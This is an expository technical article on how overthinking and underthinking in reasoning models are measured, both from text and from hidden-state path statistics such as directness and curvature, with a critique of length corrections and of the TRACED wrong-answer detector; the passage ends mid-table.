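# Overthinking and underthinking in the hidden-state paths of reasoning models

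## Hidden-state paths and the two reasoning failures

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long stretch of working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its answer. OpenAI's o1 made the approach widely known in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 models followed with publicly downloadable weights. A trace can run to thousands of words of calculation, fresh attempts and checks. This working raises accuracy on hard problems, but the reasoning can also go wrong in two recognizable ways. A model overthinks when it keeps reasoning after it has reached the correct answer, mostly by doing redundant checks. It underthinks when it leaves a promising approach before working it out.

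Researchers first described both failures by reading traces. For each word of a trace, the model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which form a path through a many-dimensional space as they change from word to word. This path might show when a model repeats itself or jumps between ideas. Whether it does is an open question, and answering it requires clear definitions of a path and of each failure.

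### From tokens to a path

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For the current token, it computes a vector at each layer, called a hidden state, which depends on the layer below and on earlier tokens. The model converts the top layer's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) points out that because predictions come directly from the hidden state, nearby states should lead to similar predictions. Distance between states should therefore carry some meaning.

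*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) uses $h_t^l$ for the hidden state at generation step $t$ and layer $l$. The hidden-state path at layer $l$ is the sequence of these states from the first token of the trace to the last. Averaging the states over each sentence gives a shorter and smoother path.

The model computes each hidden state from the entire text so far, then picks the next token partly at random. The word "path" can therefore mislead, because no object moves from one state to the next. Consecutive states may lie far apart merely because one token is a comma and the next a digit. A path that stays in one place does not mean that the model has stopped computing.

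Recording a path is simple but requires the model's weights. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) describes letting the model write its text, then running the finished text through the model again and storing the final-layer state at every token, starting with the last token of the prompt. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) instead uses states from five evenly spaced layers, recorded every ten tokens, and separates the trace from the answer at the marker that ends the model's reasoning. Makers of closed models give customers only text, and sometimes only a summary of the reasoning, so outside studies of hidden-state paths have to use open models.

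### Overthinking as first described

The idea of overthinking goes back to December 2024, when Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked several models "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" Models in the style of o1 used on average 1,953% more tokens than conventional ones, or roughly twenty times as many. One response from QwQ-32B-Preview had the correct answer by token 39 but ran to 901 tokens and contained 13 separate solutions.

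A "solution" here is a part of the response that explicitly contains an answer. The end of the first correct solution marks the first correct answer, and the score for overthinking, *outcome efficiency*, is the share of the response that the model had written by then:

$$\xi_O = \frac{1}{N}\left(s_1\frac{F_1}{T_1} + s_2\frac{F_2}{T_2} + \dots + s_N\frac{F_N}{T_N}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of problems, $T_i$ the number of tokens in response $i$, and $F_i$ the number of tokens up to the first correct answer. The factor $s_i$ is 1 if the response contains a correct solution anywhere and 0 otherwise. For the "2 plus 3" response, the ratio is 39/901, or 4.3%. On MATH500, which has 500 high school competition problems, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 52.3% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.0%. On ASDIV, a set of elementary school problems, they scored lower, at 41.9% and 45.9%. When a response contained the correct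 answer, the first solution already had it more than 92% of the time.

Outcome efficiency reflects accuracy as well as the tokens generated after the first correct answer, because an unsolved problem contributes zero. Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model that gives one solution and stops, gets 75.4% on MATH500, which is its accuracy. QwQ and R1 solve over 90% of the same problems, so their low scores come mostly from tokens after the first correct answer.

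Those tokens may not all be wasted, since a second derivation by another method can be useful when the model has no answer key to check the first against. Chen and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o group the solutions by strategy. The 13 solutions to "2 plus 3" fell into seven groups, and only 35.8% of the tokens belonged to a solution that introduced a new strategy. For QwQ on MATH500, the figure was 71.2%. Plain repetition is therefore considerably rarer on competition problems than outcome efficiency alone would suggest, and a fair part of the "overthinking" there consists of checks by a different method.

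### Underthinking as first described

In January 2025, much of the same team described the opposite failure in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They divided each response into *thoughts*, stretches that follow one approach, separated by *switches*. To find the switches, they collected expressions such as "alternatively" and had Llama-3.3-70B decide whether each use opened a new approach or was only a habit of style. They used hard problems from the top difficulty level of MATH500, the AIME mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. On average, incorrect responses had 225% more tokens and 418% more switches than correct ones.

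These counts compare incorrect with correct answers, and by themselves they do not establish underthinking. Harder problems produce more switches and more errors alike. A model may also switch because it does not understand the problem and no approach is getting anywhere. To separate that case from real underthinking, Wang and colleagues gave each thought to two judge models, which had to decide whether it would lead to the correct answer if someone carried it through. Over 70% of incorrect responses contained at least one thought that passed. The underthinking score builds on this judgment:

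$$\xi_{UT} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{C_1}{T_1} + \frac{C_2}{T_2} + \dots + \frac{C_N}{T_N}\right)$$

Here $N$ counts only incorrect responses, and $C_i$ is the number of tokens up to the end of the first correct thought. If a response has no correct thought, $C_i = T_i$ and it adds nothing to the score. In one AIME response of 7,681 tokens and 25 thoughts, the first thought was correct and ended at token 411, for a score of 0.946. Average scores ranged from 37.0% for DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2024 to 75.7% for an earlier preview of R1 on the same test. A stronger model did not always have a lower score. On the hard MATH500 problems, R1 had both the highest accuracy and the highest underthinking score.

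The 70% figure is probably somewhat too high. The judges had the correct answer in their prompt, yet they still accepted about 18% of 55 thoughts known to be wrong. If such errors were independent, a response made up of six wrong thoughts would have a 70% chance of containing at least one that the judges marked correct. Errors on the same problem surely cluster, which lowers that chance, but a response with 25 thoughts gives the judges many chances to make a mistake. A recent follow-up, *SteadyThought* (2026), does report the same pattern, in which models often find a reliable thought early and still go on to switch many times. Both works discourage switching, and Wang and colleagues do so by penalizing the words that introduce a switch.

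### Later measurements of where a trace could have stopped

The 2026 studies measure the overrun on more models, and they disagree about where it begins. Two of them, like the original work, look for the point where the correct answer first appears in the text. *DyCon* (2026) had a language-model judge mark the earliest step containing the correct answer, and the median position of that step was well before the middle of the trace for every model. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) runs a parser and a verifier on each sentence in turn, and cautions that the boundary marks where a correct answer becomes verifiable, so some of the text after it may still be useful.

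A model may also be able to give a correct answer before that answer appears in the text. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) cut correct traces after each step, inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, and asked the model for its answer. They defined the boundary as the earliest cut at which this forced answer was right. Across four models and two mathematics benchmarks, between 61% and 93% of the steps came after the boundary. The median boundary was the first step in six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. When gpt-4o-mini read the same truncated traces instead, the share of steps after the boundary fell to between 31% and 60%. The largest drop was for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on MATH-500, from 90.9% to 31.0%.

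Zhai and colleagues attribute the gap to Qwen3's affinity with the style of its own traces. It is at least as plausible that a strong model can solve many of these problems with hardly any written working, so the first step of the trace gets credit for an answer the model could have given from the question alone. Their search cannot rule this out because it starts at one step rather than zero.

Step-wise truncation probing, which Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, introduced, does include zero, and it replaces the single forced answer with a rate. For each question they sampled 16 traces. They cut each trace at intervals averaging 256 tokens and drew 16 answers at every cut. $P(k)$ is the share of correct answers after the first $k$ steps, $L(k)$ the number of tokens kept, and $n$ the number of steps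 in the whole trace. With $k^*$ as the earliest cut at which $P$ reaches its maximum, two numbers describe the trace:

$$OR = 1-\frac{L(k^*)}{L(n)}, \qquad AD = P(k^*)-P(n)$$

The overthinking ratio, $OR$, is the share of tokens after the peak. The accuracy degradation, $AD$, is the accuracy lost between the peak and the end. Over six models and four groups of benchmarks, $OR$ was 64.3% and $AD$ was 9.03 percentage points. A higher $OR$ did not always come with a higher $AD$. On MATH500, $OR$ was 78.8% and $AD$ was only 1.83 points, while on GPQA, $OR$ was 61.4% and $AD$ was 16.98 points.

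Two features of the method inflate these figures. The highest of many noisy estimates will usually be above the true peak. Also, taken literally, the formula sets $k^*$ to zero for a question that the model never gets right, so the whole trace counts as overthinking. Still, most late steps left $P$ unchanged, which is consistent with redundant work.

In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) use a different boundary, the earliest step at which a trial answer matches the model's own final answer, right or wrong. In five models on five benchmarks, 41–52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step. The measure needs no answer key, and it describes how long a model continues after settling on an answer rather than after reaching a correct one.

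### Correct answers that the model reaches and then loses

The difference matters because models do abandon correct answers. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) forced the model to answer before the first line of a trace and after every line. They called overthinking *verbose* if the final answer was still correct and *harmful* if it had become wrong. In Qwen3, harmful overthinking affected 22.1% of GPQA questions and 33.3% of AIME 2025 questions. Stopping each AIME trace at its first correct point would have raised accuracy from 58.3% to 91.7%, but finding that point requires the answer key. Once a trace had reached a correct answer, the chance that the model would still give it fell quickly with further reasoning and leveled off around 0.2 after roughly 100 steps.

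Guan and colleagues found an average loss of only 4.88 points on AIME problems from three years, and under 3 for their two Qwen3 models. The models are not identical, but the counting rule probably explains much of the gap between these results and Caldarella and colleagues' one-in-three figure. Caldarella and colleagues count a question as reached if a single forced answer anywhere in the trace is right, and Qwen3's AIME traces averaged 372 lines, which gave many chances for a lucky hit. Under truncation probing, an answer that comes up once in 16 draws counts as only about six percent of a success. Guessing should inflate the single-hit count further on multiple-choice questions. However, Caldarella and colleagues point out that harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones in their tests on vision-language models, the opposite of what guessing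 would produce. The loss of correct answers looks real, and substantial on GPQA under both methods, but the one-in-three figure for AIME is better read as an upper bound.

The same finding limits a popular explanation for why models reason too long. Zhai and colleagues argue that this happens because training rewards correct answers regardless of length, and they offer a proof that no finite stopping time is optimal under that reward. Such a result holds only if further reasoning never lowers the chance of a correct answer. When further reasoning does lower it, a reward for correctness alone already favors stopping.

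### One trace with both failures

An invented example shows how the definitions fit together. The question is how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, and the answer is 47.

| Thought | Tokens | What the model writes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Counts 33 multiples of 3 and 20 of 5, notes that some numbers are in both groups, then "Alternatively" | Underthinking: a promising approach, left one subtraction short |
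| 2 | 70 | Finds 5 such numbers among the first ten integers, guesses 50, then finds only 4 in the next ten | Dead end, sound switch |
| 3 | 30 | Divides 100 by 3 + 5 and gets 12.5, which cannot be a count | Dead end, sound switch |
| 4 | 60 | Returns to the first approach, subtracts the 6 multiples of 15, gets 47 | First correct answer in the text, at token 200 |
| 5 | 80 | Lists the multiples of 15 again, gets 47 again | Overthinking |
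| 6 | 120 | Counts the 53 numbers divisible by neither, subtracts from 100, gets 47 | Overthinking, though by a new route |

In a variant of this example, the model miscounts in thought 6, finds 54 numbers instead of 53, and gives 46 as its final answer. We also assume that a forced answer at the end of thought 1 would have been 47, since the missing subtraction is easy. With each thought counted as one step, the published measures have the following values.

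| Measure | Trace ends with 47 | Trace ends with 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome efficiency (Chen and colleagues) | 200/400 = 50% | 50% |
| Redundant steps (Zhai and colleagues) | 5 of 6 = 83% | undefined |
| Tokens after the final answer is first available (Min and colleagues) | 360/400 = 90% | 0% |
| Type of overthinking (Caldarella and colleagues) | verbose | harmful |
| Underthinking score (Wang and colleagues) | undefined | 1 − 40/400 = 0.90 |

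"First correct answer" and "first statement of the final answer" coincide only when the trace ends correctly and the answer is not available before the model writes it down. If the trace ends with the wrong answer, 46, that answer first appears in the last line, so there is no overthinking when the boundary is the first statement of the final answer. The wrong ending also makes one stretch of text count as both harmful overthinking and underthinking. The two labels differ in how much work remained when the model moved on. Forced answering requires the answer at once, whereas Wang and colleagues' judges may finish the thought first.

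The example also shows why comparing correct with incorrect answers is not a substitute for comparing either failure with sound reasoning. The trace that ends with 47 contains both failures, but a study that sorts traces by their answers would label it "correct". It would label the twin trace "incorrect", although both traces have the same first 280 tokens and the same hidden states for those tokens.

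### Switching can also be overthinking

Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, give good reason to distinguish checking from overthinking and switching from underthinking. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to break traces into small units that each contain an answer, and to label each unit's relation to earlier ones as verification, correction, backtracking or a new branch. From the labels they drew a graph for each trace, whose nodes are the answers the model proposed in its text rather than hidden states. Two patterns stood out among traces with at least three different answers.

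In the *Late Landing* pattern, the model moves through wrong answers, reaches the right one late, and then verifies it repeatedly. Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B behave this way. In the *Explorer* pattern, typical of the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, the correct answer can appear at any stage, often early, but the model then tries alternatives, backtracks, and sometimes discards the correct answer. On a set of date calculations, the Explorer model would have been right 63.25% of the time if stopped after eight units, but was right only 52.87% of the time when allowed to finish. For Qwen3-32B the corresponding figures were 84.76% and 83.84%, so its extra checking took time but barely changed its accuracy.

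An Explorer trace contains many switches, and those after the first correct answer are overthinking. A count of switches alone therefore cannot identify overthinking or underthinking. We also need to know whether each switch comes before or after the first correct answer, and whether the approach the model left was any good.

### Three hypotheses about the path

All the measurements so far use the text or a forced answer. Three hypotheses link the failures to the geometry of the path.

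Overthinking might appear as a *stall*, a stretch in which the path stays within a small region. A check that restates what the trace already contains gives the model little new to represent, so the long verifications of the Late Landing pattern are a natural place to look for stalls. Overthinking might also appear as a *loop*, in which the path repeats a sequence of earlier states. The text of the "2 plus 3" response repeats in a similar way, with solutions 1, 6 and 11 all stating the same fact. A single return to an earlier state is a revisit rather than a loop, and it can be the right step, as in thought 4 of the invented trace. Underthinking might appear as *scattered jumps*, a series of moves between distant regions with no consistent direction, one for each abandoned approach.

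Any of these could be false. The hidden states may keep changing even when the wording repeats, because each repetition follows a longer text. A sentence that starts with "alternatively" may continue the same approach. If Explorer traces also jump, we cannot use jumps to distinguish underthinking from overthinking.

There is some reason to look for these failures inside the model. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports work in which executing a step, reflecting on it and moving to another correspond to separate directions among the hidden states, and changing the states along such a direction suppresses excess deliberation. This is evidence about what the states encode, but it doesn't establish that overthinking or underthinking gives the path a particular shape. Testing that would require comparing stretches of overthinking or underthinking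 with sound reasoning of similar length. Most geometric studies instead compare correct with incorrect answers, because a final answer is much easier to grade than a decision to switch.

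## Measuring a path and correcting for its length

Testing for stalls, loops and scattered jumps requires statistics that reduce a path to a few numbers. The common ones measure how far the path gets, how straight it is and how sharply it turns. They are simple to compute, but they depend on choices made before measurement and, in most cases, on the length of the trace.

### Choices before the measurement

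A researcher first has to choose a layer, and results from one layer may not hold at another. *Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the final layer. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) uses middle layers, 15 to 25.

The next choice is what counts as a point on the path. Jiang and colleagues use the state at every token, which includes all the small jumps between tokens. Averaging the states in each sentence removes most of these jumps, but also any change within the sentence. Sampling every tenth token keeps the jumps but skips most of the states. Biologists who track animals face the same choice. In *Animal trajectory analysis with trajr*, a guide to software for analyzing animal paths, McLean notes that there are no clear guidelines. Steps that are too short make neighboring moves strongly correlated, and steps that are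 too long lose information.

Distances also depend on the space in which they are measured. In raw hidden states, a few coordinates with very large values can dominate every distance even if they barely affect the next token. Jiang and colleagues therefore measure the length of a move $v$ as $\|W_U v\|$, where $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn a final-layer state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A move is long if it changes those scores a lot. They then keep only eight directions. They compute the covariance of the moves separately for correct and incorrect traces, rescale the incorrect-trace covariance to the size of the correct-trace covariance, subtract it from the correct-trace covariance, and take the directions with the largest remaining values.

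This procedure favors directions in which correct traces move a lot relative to incorrect ones, so it contributes to any difference between them that the path statistics later show. The contribution is probably modest, since the method detected wrong answers almost as accurately without the projection. But overthinking or underthinking may show along different directions from those chosen to separate correct from incorrect answers.

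### Four path statistics

Suppose a path has states $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_T$, and therefore $T$ moves $v_t = z_t - z_{t-1}$. The net displacement $\Delta$ is the straight-line distance from the first state to the last, and the path length $L$ is the sum of the lengths of the moves:

$$\Delta = \|z_T - z_0\|, \qquad L = \|v_1\| + \|v_2\| + \dots + \|v_T\|$$

Dividing the net displacement by the number of moves gives the displacement per step, which Jiang and colleagues call progress. Dividing it by the path length gives the directness:

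$$M = \frac{\Delta}{T}, \qquad D = \frac{\Delta}{L}$$

Directness is 1 for a straight line and 0 for a path that ends where it began. Displacement per step has no upper limit because it grows with the size of the moves.

For curvature, Jiang and colleagues treat each move as a velocity and the change from one move to the next, $a_t = v_{t+1} - v_t$, as an acceleration:

$$\kappa_t = \frac{\sqrt{\|v_t\|^2\|a_t\|^2 - (v_t\cdot a_t)^2}}{\|v_t\|^3 + \epsilon}$$

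The tiny constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. They average $\kappa_t$ over the interior points of the path and interpret a high average as unstable reasoning.

The numerator is the area of the parallelogram that $v_t$ and $a_t$ span. Replacing $a_t$ with $v_{t+1}$ leaves that area unchanged, so the formula has a simpler form. With $\theta_t$ as the angle between one move and the next, and ignoring $\epsilon$,

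$$\kappa_t = \frac{\|v_{t+1}\|\,\sin\theta_t}{\|v_t\|^2}$$

### Four small paths

The following invented paths have four moves each in two dimensions. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but the formulas are the same.

| Path | States | Displacement per step | Directness | Mean curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (3,0), (4,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stall | (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (2,0.1), (2.1,0.1) | 0.53 | 0.96 | 3.37 |
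| Loop | (0,0), (1,0), (1,1), (0,1), (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Jumps | (0,0), (3,0), (0,4), (3,4), (0,8) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

No single statistic identifies a failure, and a researcher who used only one could easily mistake one shape for another. If we read displacement per step as progress, the jumps make the fastest progress, twice that of the straight path. If we read curvature as instability, the stall is by far the least stable path and the jumps are nearly smooth. Directness does distinguish the loop, but it hardly separates the stall from a straight line.

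The stalled path gets its high directness from the two long moves at the start. Over its last two moves alone, the displacement per step is 0.07 and the directness is 0.71. A statistic for the whole trace can therefore miss a stall that takes up half of the moves. This matters for overthinking, which by definition affects only the part after the first correct answer.

Sampling only some of the states can hide a path's shape. If we keep every second state, the jumps become (0,0), (0,4) and (0,8), a straight path with a directness of 1 and no curvature. The loop becomes (0,0), (1,1) and (0,0), and its curvature also drops to zero.

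### What the curvature formula responds to

The stall's curvature comes almost entirely from the corner between its two tiny moves. Both moves are 0.1 long and they meet at a right angle, so $\kappa = 0.1/0.1^2 = 10$. The same corner between moves of length 1 would have a curvature of 1.

The curvature measure is not scale-invariant, although Jiang and colleagues write that dividing by the cube of the velocity makes it so. Doubling every move multiplies the numerator by four and the denominator by eight, which halves the curvature. This is normal for curvature, since a large circle bends more gently than a small one, but it means a path scores as more unstable than an enlarged copy of itself.

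The effect should be strong in hidden states. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so for a noisy path $\sin\theta_t$ is about 1 and the curvature is roughly one divided by the length of a move. The average curvature then mostly reflects how small the moves are, and the smallest moves contribute the most.

The formula also gives zero for an exact reversal, because $\sin 180° = 0$, so a path that alternates between two states, A, B, A, B, A, has no curvature. This is a problem for Jiang and colleagues' interpretation of high curvature as a "hesitation loop" in which the model goes back and forth between exploring and reconsidering. A real path would not return to exactly the same point, but the closer it comes to doing so, the lower its curvature.

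Their derivation uses $1-\cos\theta$ instead, which has neither problem. A third measure, Menger curvature, is one over the radius of the circle through three consecutive states. The table compares the three measures for two moves of length 1.

| Angle between the moves | Curvature as Jiang and colleagues measure it | $1-\cos\theta$, from their derivation | Menger curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (straight on) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
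| 90° | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 170° | 0.17 | 1.98 | 1.99 |
| 180° (exact reversal) | 0 | 2 | undefined |
| Effect of doubling both moves | halves | none | halves |

Two studies that both report "curvature" may therefore disagree about the same path, and most sharply about one that doubles back on itself.

### Why long paths look less direct

Length causes a bigger problem than the choice of formula. Consider a random walk in which every move has length $s$ and a direction unrelated to the earlier ones. Squaring the net displacement gives one term for each move and one for each pair of moves. The pair terms average to zero because the directions are unrelated, so only the $T$ single terms remain:

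$$\text{average of } \Delta^2 = Ts^2, \qquad \Delta \approx s\sqrt{T}, \qquad L = sT, \qquad D \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}$$

A random walk of 100 moves has a directness of about 0.1, and one of 10,000 moves has a directness of about 0.01, even though the two walks differ only in length.

This is familiar in fields that study movement. *Quantification of cell migration*, a review of methods for tracking cells, defines the same ratio and notes that net displacement shrinks relative to the distance traveled as the interval grows. McLean reports that *How to reliably estimate the tortuosity of an animal's path* (Benhamou, 2004) accepted the ratio as a measure for an animal that keeps to a compass direction but not for one that moves at random.

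Displacement per step has the same weakness. Dividing by $T$ removes the effect of length only if the path keeps a steady direction. For a random walk, $M \approx s/\sqrt{T}$, which still falls as the trace gets longer. The incorrect responses in Wang and colleagues' study were 3.25 times as long as the correct ones. If both were random walks with moves of the same size, the incorrect ones would have 45% less displacement per step, even with no difference in how the model reasons.

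Jiang and colleagues derive the random walk themselves but use it to describe incorrect reasoning. In their theory, each move is the sum of a logical drift and random noise. They assume that drift dominates in correct reasoning and noise dominates in incorrect reasoning. From this they derive that displacement grows in proportion to $T$ when the reasoning is correct and to $\sqrt{T}$ when it is incorrect.

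Most real paths presumably lie between these extremes. A path can combine a weak drift with much larger noise. It can also hover, with each state drawn independently from the same cloud of points. The distance from the first state to the last then does not grow with $T$, so directness falls as $1/T$. The next table gives approximate values for traces sampled every ten tokens.

| Kind of path | 1,000 tokens (100 moves) | 10,000 tokens (1,000 moves) |
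|---|---|---|
| Drift one tenth the size of the noise | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Random walk | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Hovering in one region | 0.01 | 0.001 |

A tenfold increase in length can therefore reduce directness by less than a third or by 90%, depending on a property of the path that we don't know in advance. To correct for length, we have to assume or estimate how fast directness falls as a path gets longer.

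### Directness and difficulty after a length correction

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, May 2026) is the most careful study of this problem so far. It examines whether a reasoning model follows a different kind of path on a harder problem or just a longer one. Its main comparison is between easier and harder problems, so it does not compare correct answers with incorrect ones, or overthinking or underthinking with sound reasoning.

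The study uses six pairs of models, each with a reasoning model and a conventional baseline from the same family. Four of the reasoning models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on traces from R1. The other two are QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning. Every model ran five times on each of the same 500 programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, 500 mathematics problems from MATH, and 500 logic puzzles from SATBench, which ask whether a list of conditions can all be true together. Where a baseline had no marker for the end of its reasoning, the path stopped at the first sign of an answer, such as the start of a code block.

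To put the problems on one scale of difficulty, Gjølbye and colleagues fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives each language model $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and each problem $i$ a difficulty $b_i$, and assumes that

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ solves problem } i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

The difficulty estimates come from the results of 32 models and were made separately for each domain. They correlate only moderately with independent measures: 0.55 with Codeforces ratings, 0.42 with the levels in MATH and 0.56 with the number of conditions in the puzzles. The estimates describe what is hard for language models, which may differ from what is hard for people.

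The length correction is a regression. For each model and layer, Gjølbye and colleagues averaged the directness over the runs of each problem and fitted

$$\bar{D}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log N_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $N_i$ is the average number of tokens in the trace. The residual $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the directness that length does not predict. If the fitted line predicts 0.030 for a trace and the measured value is 0.034, the residual is +0.004, so the path is slightly more direct than usual for its length. The final step is to rank the problems by difficulty and by residual and compute the correlation between the two rankings. The reported value for each model is the median over five layers.

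Before the correction for length, the reasoning models' paths were less direct on harder Codeforces problems, with a median correlation of −0.73 between difficulty and directness. After correcting for length, the median was +0.41 and all six reasoning models had positive correlations, so their paths on harder problems were more direct for their length. The baselines had a corrected median of −0.04. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's 32B model, which share a baseline but were trained differently, had almost identical corrected correlations of 0.41 and 0.40.

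The effect was much smaller in mathematics. The table lists the corrected medians, with separate values for correct and incorrect traces.

| Domain | Models | All traces | Correct only | Incorrect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | Reasoning | +0.41 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Codeforces | Baseline | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| MATH | Reasoning | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| MATH | Baseline | −0.11 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
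| SATBench | Reasoning | +0.26 | +0.51 | +0.31 |
| SATBench | Baseline | +0.24 | +0.23 | +0.16 |

The paper says the correlation reversed sign in all three domains. This overstates the MATH result, because +0.05 is close to zero and the baseline correlations stayed negative. On SATBench the correlation became positive, but about equally in both groups of models, so reasoning training does not explain the change. It also varied by layer, from −0.30 at one layer to +0.49 at another in the typical reasoning model. On Codeforces the correlation was positive at every layer.

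The Codeforces correlation was already present in the first tenth of the trace and then stayed about the same. Redundant checking after the first correct answer would mostly come later, so overthinking is unlikely to explain the correlation. The correlation does go along with more changes of strategy and expressions of doubt in the text.

### How far the correction can be trusted

A straight line in $\log N$ is one guess about how directness falls with length, and Gjølbye and colleagues tried three other corrections. The first uses $N^{-1/2}$, as for a random walk. The second fits the logarithm of directness against the logarithm of length, which allows any power of $N$. The third compares only traces of similar length, in bins. They then checked how closely each correction matched the original in ranking the models by the strength of the effect. The $N^{-1/2}$ ranking agreed closely (+0.96),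 the log-log ranking was unrelated (−0.003), and binning tended to reverse the order (−0.62).

The gap between reasoning models and baselines on Codeforces remained under all four corrections, but its size varied. Binning should weaken any correlation because it narrows the range of difficulties within each bin, and a ranking of only eleven models is noisy. Still, the two corrections that assume the least about the effect of length are the ones whose results conflict with the main result. The direction of the Codeforces finding seems reasonably secure, but the value of +0.41 depends on one form of correction.

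Gjølbye and colleagues also computed how much the Menger curvature varies along each path. On Codeforces, the reasoning models' curvature varied less on harder problems, with a corrected median of −0.52, compared with about zero for the baselines. The size of this effect depends on the correction, with Codeforces medians ranging from −0.50 to −0.02 (effectively zero) across the four corrections. The paper presents the statistic as less sensitive to this choice, and it does rank the models more consistently.

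Other checks gave better results. Changing the rule for where the reasoning ends made little difference for the reasoning models, and randomly reassigning the difficulties on Codeforces produced no comparable correlation. For one model, the correlation was +0.51 with 30 runs per problem and averaged +0.44 with random subsets of five runs.

The researchers also looked for a cause of the correlation. They trained a probe, here a linear model that predicts difficulty from hidden states, and used it to find a direction along which difficulty increases. If the model used this direction to adapt its path, interfering with it should change the correlation. Removing the direction from the recorded states left the correlation practically unchanged. So did removing further directions until a probe could no longer predict difficulty. On Codeforces, the correlation was 0.4829 before and 0.4828 after.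 The correlation in the recorded paths therefore does not depend on those few directions. The test cannot show whether the model uses them, because the researchers edited the states after the text was complete.

In a steering test, Gjølbye and colleagues added a multiple of the difficulty direction to the hidden state at each step while the model was writing, using nine strengths from −3 to +3. For comparison, they did the same with a random direction and with one at right angles to the difficulty direction. The correlation didn't steadily rise or fall with strength for any of the three, and the length of the reasoning stayed within 5%. But the test was too noisy to rule out a moderate effect. The three conditions are identical at strength zero, where nothing is added, yet they gave correlations of 0.53, 0.37 and 0.32. The cause of the Codeforces effect remains unknown.

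### Windows of equal length

Overthinking makes a trace longer, because the model continues after its first correct answer. Regression on length subtracts whatever length predicts, so it may also subtract part of the effect of overthinking. Cutting windows with the same number of tokens from both kinds of reasoning avoids this, because every window then has the same number of moves.

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* holds length constant in this way, using windows of seven tokens in a task about moving through a grid. The windows were straighter after a long context than after a short one, by 0.75 standard deviations on the main measure and 1.39 on one based on Menger curvature. This may be because the model learns the grid's layout as it reads, rather than because of the amount of text. In either case, a window's shape can depend on what precedes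 it, and the stretches after a first correct answer always come late in the trace. A fair comparison would therefore match windows of overthinking with windows of sound reasoning of the same length and with a similar amount of text before them.

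## How the paths of correct and incorrect answers differ

Most studies of path shape sort traces by whether their final answers are correct. This is of little use for studying overthinking, because much of it happens in traces that end correctly. It is more useful for studying underthinking, but a model can also answer incorrectly without having abandoned a promising approach, because it made an arithmetic error or didn't know a fact.

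### A detector with two features

Jiang and colleagues combined two measures from the previous section, displacement per token ($M$) and mean curvature ($K$), into a detector of wrong answers called TRACED. After measuring both along the eight directions chosen from labeled traces, TRACED compares the pair $(M, K)$ with two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, one fitted to correct traces and one to incorrect traces, and chooses the likelier. This assumes that correct and incorrect answers are equally common. With $\mu$ for the mean of each group and $\Sigma$ for its covariance, TRACED labels a trace correct if

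$$\log\frac{\mathcal{N}(M,K;\,\mu_{\text{correct}},\Sigma_{\text{correct}})}{\mathcal{N}(M,K;\,\mu_{\text{incorrect}},\Sigma_{\text{incorrect}})} > 0$$

Jiang and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two conventional ones on six benchmarks: GPQA, MATH, GSM8K (grade school word problems), TheoremQA (applying theorems), Social IQA (everyday social situations) and a set of questions about the morals of fables. They sampled ten traces per question and put all ten in either the calibration data or the test data. This stops the detector from recognizing a question it has seen, but the detector can still learn what hard questions generally look like.

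The analysis also excluded every trace that hit the token limit, which was 16,384 for the reasoning models. A model stuck in an endless loop always hits that limit, so this removes the clearest examples of one failure that the geometry is supposed to reveal.

### TRACED against a linear probe

The main baseline is a linear probe that uses only the last token's hidden state. The table gives each method's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random correct trace above a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

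| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B: TRACED | Probe | Qwen3-4B-Thinking: TRACED | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.830 | 0.759 | 0.705 | 0.760 |
| MATH | 0.749 | 0.747 | 0.850 | 0.791 |
| GSM8K | 0.806 | 0.800 | 0.783 | 0.777 |
| TheoremQA | 0.873 | 0.844 | 0.764 | 0.736 |
| Social IQA | 0.754 | 0.710 | 0.719 | 0.682 |
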